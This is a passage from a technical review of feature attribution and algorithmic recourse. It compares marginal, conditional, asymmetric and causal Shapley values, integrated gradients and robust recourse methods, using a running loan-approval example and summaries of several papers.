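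Changing the comparison group fixes the threshold problem but not the causal one, because the value function is still marginal and income gets zero whatever the group. A causal value function can be combined with the new comparison group to address both. Suppose we compare the average earner, under the original threshold of 0, with an approved applicant whose income is 2 and savings are 1. Lowering the approved applicant's income to 0 would lower their savings to 0 and their score from 2 to 0, so income receives −2 and savings receive the remaining −6. Income no longer gets a misleading zero, though it would if the approved applicant's income were also average.

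In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examine when the two kinds of explanation coincide. They warn against naively reading a counterfactual as a list of feature importances. For example, income may still be important even if a counterfactual changes only savings.

### Neighbours who need opposite advice

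Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can both point people towards a change that works and give similar people similar advice. This applies even to methods that don't use Shapley values and are designed purely to give advice.

Their definition of advice is permissive. A person with features x can move at most a distance δ, perhaps with further restrictions, and is satisfied with any new profile y that brings enough benefit. An attribution φ(x) is recourse sensitive if it points from x towards some satisfactory y within reach:

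φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0

The attribution φ(x) can have any length, and if several directions would satisfy the person, it can point in any of them. If no change within reach would satisfy the person, it can take any value. Robustness means that φ is continuous, so a small change in x never makes the attribution jump.

The conflict arises even with one feature and the function f(x) = x². Suppose everyone can change x by up to 2 and wants to raise their score by at least 1.

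1. A person at x = 1 has a score of 1. Moving right to 3 gives a score of 9. Moving left reaches −1 at best, where the score is 1 again. This person has to go right, so the attribution must be positive.
2. A person at x = −1 is the mirror image and has to go left, so the attribution must be negative.
3. For anyone between −0.75 and 0.75, both directions work.
4. A continuous attribution that is negative at −1 and positive at 1 has to pass through zero somewhere. It can't do so where only one direction works, because there its sign is fixed, so it does so between −0.75 and 0.75.
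5. The person at that point could succeed by moving either way, but an attribution of zero tells them to stay where they are.

The general theorem is that, for any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some continuous model creates this conflict. The theorem requires only mild conditions, chiefly that some people have something to gain and that their features can be changed.

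Translating Shapley values into directions before acting on them does not avoid the theorem. Savings receive −6 in the running example, and no sensible applicant would respond by cutting them. People instead reason that a below-average value with a negative attribution should go up. But if the attributions change continuously, and so does the rule that turns them and the person's own features into a direction, then the resulting direction is also continuous and the theorem applies to it.

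Fokkema and colleagues also show cases where existing methods fail. SmoothGrad averages the slope of f over slightly altered copies of the input. For f = x² this gives 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, so the person there gets no direction to move in. Integrated gradients fails for f = exp(−x²) when people want a lower score. With a baseline of 0, its attribution is negative everywhere except at 0, so a person at x = 3 who follows it moves left, towards higher scores.

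Their practical example came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a new card for the Dutch railways, which required a photograph. A program accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. It squares the difference between their average pixel values, so the person can be either lighter or darker than the background. The researchers made 53 grey versions of one icon, labelled them by hand, and found that a threshold of about 77 brightness levels classified them all correctly. For one rejected picture, in which the person and background were equally bright, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave every pixel much the same value. Changing the picture to follow these values lightens or darkens all of it, or leaves it as it is, so the contrast stays at zero.

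Counterfactual explanations always point somewhere useful, but they jump. If a model refuses everyone inside a circle, the nearest way out is straight away from the centre, so two people on either side of the centre get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think that a method meant for recourse should give up robustness first. They describe several ways of keeping some of it:

- Accept the jumps where they occur. For a simple approval decision without restrictions, the points with more than one nearest approved profile make up a negligible share of the space. But many people may be close to such a point, and all of them have near neighbours who receive very different advice.
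- Use a model whose approved profiles form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two approved profiles is also approved. Each refused person then has a single nearest approved profile, and the direction to it changes smoothly. Linear models qualify, but few of the more flexible ones do.
- Explain the decision in more abstract features. In the photograph example, "increase the contrast" is good advice for everyone, although no single instruction about the pixels is.
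- Give people a set of directions instead of one. The set can change gradually where a single choice would have to jump.

If people can change only one feature, a continuous attribution exists exactly when one can assign everyone a workable move so that groups with different moves never border each other.

The theorem does not rule out a suitable attribution for the bank in the running example, because the bank approves all profiles with savings of at least 0, and these form a convex region. "Raise your savings by the shortfall" is correct for everyone the bank refuses, and the shortfall varies smoothly with savings. An attribution therefore need not fail the average earner, whereas the theorem shows that one must fail at the centre of the circle. The average earner's income gets a zero because attributions start from the average. Adding causal knowledge does not remove the theorem's obstacle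 either. Fokkema and colleagues note that their restrictions on movement can represent the links of a causal model, and that the result then covers many such models, though not all.

### Scoring attributions against the effects of changes

Chen and colleagues tested how well attributions work as advice, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their marginal or conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. Chen and colleagues explain that conditional values give credit to features the model hardly uses, and changing those features has little effect on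 the prediction.

A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal Shapley value from the prediction. No ranking can therefore beat the marginal one on this test, and the experiment was needed only to show that the difference was large. The test also changes entries in a program, where changing one leaves the others as they were. In the running example, it would score a rise in income as worthless. One of the recorded features was age, which applicants cannot set to the average.

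Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of value function depends on the use. They want attributions that are true to the model for the loan, and attributions that are true to the data for their search for genes that affect a drug response. This is right for those two uses, but recourse does not fit well under either. An applicant needs the bank's function to score a new profile, and knowledge of how the world works causally to predict which profile their actions will produce. Conditional values capture those causal relationships only by accident, because they treat savings as evidence about income as readily as they treat income as evidence about savings.

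A more relevant test compares attributions with the effects of real interventions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this for its own method and several competing ones. Like ordinary integrated gradients, the method moves all the features in a straight line from a baseline case to the actual one, but it splits each feature's movement into a part predicted by that feature's causes and a remainder. It credits the predicted part to the causes and the remainder to the feature itself. For the original applicant, savings move from 0 to −3, with −1 due to the fall in income and −2 left over. Multiplying by the slope of 2 gives −2 to income and −4 to savings, the same as asymmetric values. The basic method passes credit back by only one causal link, but the paper extends it to longer chains.

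The researchers built random causal graphs of 100 to 1,000 features, linked by linear, curved and interacting effects. The outcome was a weighted sum of a fifth of the features, and they trained a lasso model to predict it. Because they knew the true equations, they could calculate how much the model's output would change if someone set a feature to its actual value instead of the baseline, including the effect of any resulting changes in other features. They then checked whether each method ranked the features in the same order as these effects, for 100 cases in each of five runs.

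For features without causes of their own, the ranking from causal integrated gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were slightly less accurate, and conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients were much less accurate. Causal integrated gradients also did best across all features, and took minutes where causal Shapley values took hours. Part of its lead may come from this difference in speed, because Michiels and colleagues had time to sample only ten orders per case for the Shapley methods, and four on the larger graphs.

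This is good evidence that causal attributions can recover upstream influence that marginal methods miss in large problems, but weaker evidence that they can guide a plan. The benchmark measures true effects over the same change as the attributions, from the baseline to the actual value. An average earner's income is already at the baseline, so its true effect counts as zero and the benchmark would mark an attribution of zero as correct. The method also favours original causes by design. If one feature completely determines another, the second receives no attribution, even though changing it directly would change the score. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method may give intermediate features too little weight.

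Their other tests concern genes. In one, a neural network classified 24,562 blood cells by whether researchers had exposed them to interferon. Causal integrated gradients ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon higher than the other methods did, but the other methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. A laboratory choosing what to test next may well prefer the regulatory genes. It can check the ranking by experiment, whereas a loan applicant who follows a poor ranking may lose a year.

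### When changing an input means something in the world

A person may want to know whether a change would improve the real outcome, such as their ability to repay, and not only their score. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examine when editing a model's inputs can show this. For yes-or-no features, they switch one feature from 0 to 1 in every case, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the predicted probability. In general, this average describes only an association. For example, if a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, editing the sales figure will change the prediction, but selling less ice cream would not prevent drownings.

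They prove that the average change is nonzero for exactly those features that directly cause the outcome, provided that:

- none of the features is an effect of the outcome
- the model gives the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features
- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies, so that no effects cancel by coincidence
- no relevant variable is missing from the data.

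The drowning model fails the last condition because it leaves out the weather. An accurate model that included temperature would stop responding to ice cream sales. A lender's model would fail the first condition if it used the number of payment reminders, which result from missed payments. The conditions don't require anyone to know how the features affect one another, only which ones come before the outcome.

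A causal reading is sometimes still possible when a cause is hidden. If the hidden cause has a recorded cause or a recorded effect, that feature can stand in for it and will usually show a nonzero change. Which kind of stand-in it is matters to a person deciding what to change. Suppose careful budgeting makes people repay, and the lender sees only its effect, a tidy account history. The history will appear to matter, but tidying it up without budgeting more carefully would not make anyone more likely to repay. Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible if a hidden cause has no recorded stand-in.

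Their simulations used random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, and compared the features identified by the edits with the true direct causes. Agreement was close to 100 per cent when there were no hidden causes, and between about 84 and 99 per cent when the hidden causes had stand-ins. With two to six hidden causes without stand-ins, agreement fell to between 69 and 86 per cent, and the models also became less accurate.

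An accurate model can still rank features that are not direct causes among its most important. On simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of a claim for the driver's own car with 98.6 per cent accuracy. The logistic regression's six most important entries all described direct causes, namely damage to the car and theft, but the forest's fourth most important entry was a severe accident, which is not a direct cause of the cost.

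Even when all the conditions hold, the edits reveal only direct causes. If income helps people repay only by increasing their savings, editing the income entry will not change predicted repayment, just as it did not change the bank's score. An applicant considering a better-paid job would still need an estimate of how much of the extra pay they would save.

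## How much causal knowledge each method needs, and what errors in it do

Estimating how much of a pay rise an applicant would save requires some knowledge of how income affects savings, which often nobody has. The methods differ greatly in how much of this causal knowledge they need and in how errors in it affect their results.

| Method | What the analyst must know about the features | What a mistake does |
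|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | Nothing about how they are related | There is no causal assumption to get wrong |
| Conditional Shapley values | Their joint distribution | Misestimated correlations distort the credit |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | The joint distribution and a partial causal order | A feature gets credit for effects it does not have |
| Causal Shapley values | The same, and whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence explains the correlation in each unordered group | Indirect effects appear or disappear |
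| Recourse based on average effects | A causal graph without hidden common causes, or at least bounds on the effects | The plan works for fewer people than predicted |
| Recourse guaranteed for one person | The graph and the true equations | The plan can fail for this person even if it is right on average |

### Family wealth behind income and savings

Suppose that in the running example income does not affect savings at all. Instead, family wealth W, which the bank does not record, raises both:

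X1 := W + noise1

X2 := W + noise2

Let W and the two noise terms be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. People with income X1 then have average savings of 0.5·X1, as before. Income and savings also have the same joint distribution as in the original model, X2 := 0.5·X1 + noise, if income has a variance of 2 and the noise a variance of 1, so no amount of data on these two features can show which model is right.

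The difference matters to the refused applicant, who has an income of −2 and savings of −3. In the original model, raising income by 6 led to approval. The same increase now leaves savings at −3 and the score at −6.

If the analyst puts neither feature first, the asymmetric method still gives income −1. The causal method gives income 0 if the analyst assumes that a hidden common cause explains the correlation, because setting income to −2 would not change the expected score. An analyst who wrongly assumes that income causes savings may lead the applicant to seek a pay rise that wouldn't help. Wrongly assuming that income doesn't cause savings gives income 0 even when a pay rise would have been the easier plan.

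Income's effect on savings may well explain only part of their correlation. Suppose each unit of income adds 0.2 to savings, and wealth accounts for the rest of the correlation. Then v({1}) is 2 × 0.2 × (−2) = −0.8, and the correct causal value for income is −0.4. The format that Heskes and colleagues use cannot represent this mixture. It would give −1 if the analyst said that income causes savings, and 0 if the analyst attributed the correlation to a hidden common cause. An attribution of −1 would have the right sign, but an applicant who relied on the original equation and raised their income by 6 would end up with savings of −1.8 and be refused again. They would have needed to raise their income by 15.

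### What data can settle

A causal quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the data and the analyst's assumptions gives the same value for it. The effect of income on savings is not identifiable here, because it is 0.5 in one model and 0 in the other. If the bank recorded family wealth, it could compare people with the same wealth but different incomes, and would find no difference in their average savings.

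A hidden common cause does not always prevent identification, which depends largely on which variables the hidden cause affects. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* works through a graph with a hidden common cause in which the analyst can still estimate the effects of interventions. In that example, conditional Shapley values differed significantly from do-Shapley values, partly because conditional values count an association produced by a common cause as an effect.

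Even without hidden causes, data may not determine the direction of an arrow. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) gives the example of three graphs: X1 → X2 → X3, the same chain reversed, and a fork in which X2 causes both of the others. In all three, X1 and X3 become independent once X2 is known, so tests of independence cannot distinguish the graphs. Such a set of graphs is called a Markov equivalence class. The paper concludes that several standard measures of causal effect cannot be used for explanations when the graph has to be learned from data, and proposes another measure that needs only a local part of the graph.

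Another response is to report a range. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (Bellot, 2023) gives an algorithm that computes bounds on causal effects from an equivalence class learnable from data. Narrower bounds are more useful. In the wealth example, suppose that wealth pushes income and savings in the same direction and that more income never reduces savings. Each unit of income then adds between 0 and 0.5 to savings. The applicant would learn that a pay rise of less than 6 is not enough, and that there may be no rise large enough.

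An experiment that raised incomes at random and recorded savings could settle the average effect, because the wealth model and the original model predict different results. But no experiment shows what would have happened to one person under both choices. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that in general nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, even with unlimited data of every kind. The proof uses the same kind of example as Plečko and colleagues, in which two models fit all possible data equally well but predict different outcomes for one person.

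The theorem has an exception for actions on features that do not affect any others. In the running example, raising savings by 3 is such an action, so its success does not depend on the causal equations, while the success of raising income by 6 does.

Average effects are easier to identify, but the average should be taken over people who share only those of the applicant's features that the action cannot affect. Matching on all the applicant's other features can hold fixed something that the action would change. For the pay rise, the group would be people whose income has been set to 4 and whose savings are −3. Their score is −6, but this calculation holds fixed the savings that the plan is supposed to change. Plečko and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no features in which the same mistake puts a plan's chance of success at zero, although it is really one half.

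### Plans that allow for unknown equations

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to plan recourse when the causal graph is known but the equations are not. Both assume no hidden common causes.

The first method, which is for the individual, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that averages over many possible curves, weighting each by how well it fits the data. Each curve implies a different noise term for the applicant, and so a different result for the same action. The method assumes that the noise is normally distributed and is added to the rest of the equation.

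The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of the action on people who share the features that the action cannot affect. In our two-feature example, the applicant's pay rise can affect both features, so the average would be taken over everyone.

Both methods then look for the cheapest action that leaves a margin of safety:

expected score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5

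Here the score is a probability of approval and 0.5 is the threshold. A larger γ makes plans safer but more expensive.

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on a semi-synthetic loan problem with seven features. They knew the true equations, so they could check whether each plan would work. They compared their methods with two simpler ones that each fit a single set of equations and treat it as true. The table gives results averaged over 100 runs for two kinds of classifier. Costs are percentages of a feature's range in the data.

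| Basis for the plan | Logistic regression: success | Cost | Neural network: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 |
| One fitted linear model | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 |
| One fitted nonlinear model | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 |
| Many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 |

With logistic regression, plans from the fitted linear model took almost the same effort as the best possible plans, but four out of five failed. This is probably again because the plan that takes the least effort only just reaches the threshold. Averaging over many equations removed the failures but took about 14 per cent more effort than the best plans. The method based on similar people took 50 per cent more, because it has to find an action that works for a whole group, some of whom need a larger change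 than the applicant does.

The size of the problem depended on the classifier. With a random forest, even the single fitted models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In a smaller test where the noise was not additive, the method based on similar people succeeded every time. The individual method, which assumes additive noise, succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

### Plans that allow for an unknown graph

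Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, drop the assumption that the causal graph is known. They describe a mortgage applicant for whom the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The plan that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either and takes only slightly more effort.

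A similar choice arises in the running example if the lender does not know whether income causes savings or savings cause income. Under the effort figures assumed earlier, raising income by 6 takes 6 units of effort but works only if income causes savings. Raising savings by 3 takes 9 units and works either way, so protecting against the wrong graph takes 3 extra units. If the applicant could change only income, no plan would work under both graphs. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the only changeable feature has an undetermined link to the feature the model depends on.

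The worst-case search looks for the plan that takes the least effort among those that work under every graph in the equivalence class. The graph-weighted search needs a plan to work only under a chosen share of the graphs, which the analyst can weight by plausibility. Both searches allow for unknown equations by fitting Gaussian processes to each graph.

In each test setting, Li and colleagues fitted the equations to 128 records and looked for plans for 1,000 refused people. For comparison, they ran the same search with a single graph, picked at random for each person from the candidates. The table shows how many people received a plan and, after the slash, how many of those plans worked under the true model. The graph-weighted search required a plan to succeed under 80 per cent of the graphs in the first two settings and half of them in the loan settings.

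| Setting | One random graph | Every graph | A share of the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 945 / 557 | 906 / 896 | 925 / 882 |
| 20 features, 20 graphs | 433 / 181 | 341 / 251 | 436 / 184 |
| Loan, 4 graphs, savings changeable | 946 / 912 | 937 / 925 | 937 / 909 |
| Loan, 8 graphs, savings not changeable | 143 / 121 | 19 / 17 | 202 / 186 |

With three features, relying on one guessed graph would have led almost 400 people to make changes that did not work. Requiring plans to succeed under every graph reduced that number to 10. Among people who received a plan under both approaches, this requirement added about 0.14 to the cost, when plans cost about 1.3 on average. With 20 features, it added about 0.5, when plans cost about 2.2.

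With 20 features, the graph-weighted search did no better than a guess. A plan could fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph might be one of those four. All 436 of the search's plans passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked, so a lender that could see only the fitted models would have had no warning that the other 252 would fail.

In the loan setting where people could change savings directly, even a guessed graph gave good results, probably because savings do not affect any other feature in the true loan model. When people could not change savings and the lender considered eight graphs, the worst-case search found plans for only 19 people in 1,000, while the graph-weighted search helped far more.

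When the worst-case search considers more candidate graphs, it may find no plans at all. Li and colleagues built an example with 20 possible graphs and only one changeable feature. The search found plans for all 100 people when it considered 15 of the graphs, for 38 people with 18, and for nobody with all 20.

Weighting the graphs adds a risk, because the weights can favour a wrong graph. In another test, with 500 people and a required weight of 80 per cent, equal weights produced 205 plans, of which 162 worked. Li and colleagues then put most of the weight on a wrong graph they had chosen because it was optimistic. The search produced 258 plans, of which only 38 worked. They designed this test to show the danger, so it does not measure how badly an ordinary expert's weights would do.

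These results assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no common causes are hidden. Both assumptions would fail if family wealth drove both income and savings and was left out of the candidates. A lender that considered only the graphs in which income causes savings or savings cause income, and required an action to succeed under graphs holding half of the weight, would recommend a pay rise because it is the easier action, but the pay rise would achieve nothing.

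### Graphs learned from data

Li and colleagues supplied the candidate graphs themselves. A lender would have to get them from experts or from causal discovery, which uses algorithms to infer graphs from data. Frye and colleagues note that discovery methods vary widely in performance. Li and colleagues warn that with limited data, a missing or reversed arrow can exclude the true graph from the candidates.

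Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use a learned graph for attribution. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link wherever two variables are independent given some of the others. It then adds whatever arrow directions the pattern of independences determines.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each link across the graphs that remain possible.
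3. The method computes Shapley values with a causal value function based on the graph, and multiplies each by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome.
4. It rescales the results so that they again add up to the gap between the score and the average.

Ng and colleagues report that this reduced the attributions of features that were merely correlated with the outcome, in both synthetic and real data. This result follows largely from the method's design, which gives zero attribution to any feature without a causal path to the outcome in the learned graph. A zero can be wrong as a description of the model, even when the graph is correct. For example, if a lender's model relies on the number of payment reminders, which missed payments cause, the method would still give reminders zero attribution.

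The rescaling can also magnify errors in the estimated strengths. Suppose two features have causal Shapley values of +3 and −2, for a score 1 above average, and equal shares of the causal effect. Multiplying each value by its share gives 1.5 and −1, and rescaling these to add up to 1 restores +3 and −2. If the algorithm instead estimates the shares as ⅓ and ⅔, the products are 1 and −4/3. These add up to −1/3, so rescaling multiplies both by −3, and the attributions become −3 and +4, each with the wrong sign.

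Someone who wants to use a learned graph for attribution will find little reassurance here. Witter and colleagues' do-Shapley method can work with learned graphs, but they list its sensitivity to a wrong graph as a question for future work.

### Partial knowledge or none

Frye and colleagues reply that partial knowledge still helps, as the crude ordering in their census experiment did. Using facts that few people would dispute seems better than ignoring them.

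This reply is convincing for the pairs of features that the analyst can order. For the rest, asymmetric values rely on correlation, which is why income received −1 in the wealth example. An analyst who leaves a relationship open in this method therefore still makes a claim about it. With causal values, the analyst can specify that a correlation is not an effect. Causal values are also less sensitive to some mistakes, as in the XOR example. In the wealth example, wrongly assuming that income causes savings gives income −1 with causal values and −2 with asymmetric values, when the correct figure is 0.

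The marginal value for income is 0 in every version of the example. It doesn't depend on what affects savings, so learning about family wealth wouldn't change it. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know what the bank's program does. But the value is 0 whether a pay rise would win the loan or do nothing, so it can't help the applicant choose between the two plans.

An applicant who looked only at marginal values would probably try to raise savings, which works in every version. This is partly luck, because the bank uses a feature that does not affect any other. The same approach would fail with the lender that compares income with spending.

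These recourse experiments do not show whether a partly wrong graph is better than none. Karimi and colleagues left non-causal methods out of their comparison because it was unclear whether the features that an action affects should be allowed to change and, if not, how much effort a person would need to hold them constant.

An analyst who is unsure of the order can check how much it matters. Lee and colleagues propose "priority sweeping", which gradually changes how early one feature tends to appear while leaving everything else unchanged. In the running example with no fixed order, this would move income's attribution from −2, when income always comes first, to 0, when it always comes last. With a range this wide, the analyst should not rely on any single figure. But the sweep cannot reverse an arrow that the analyst has supplied as certain, so it cannot detect an error in that arrow.
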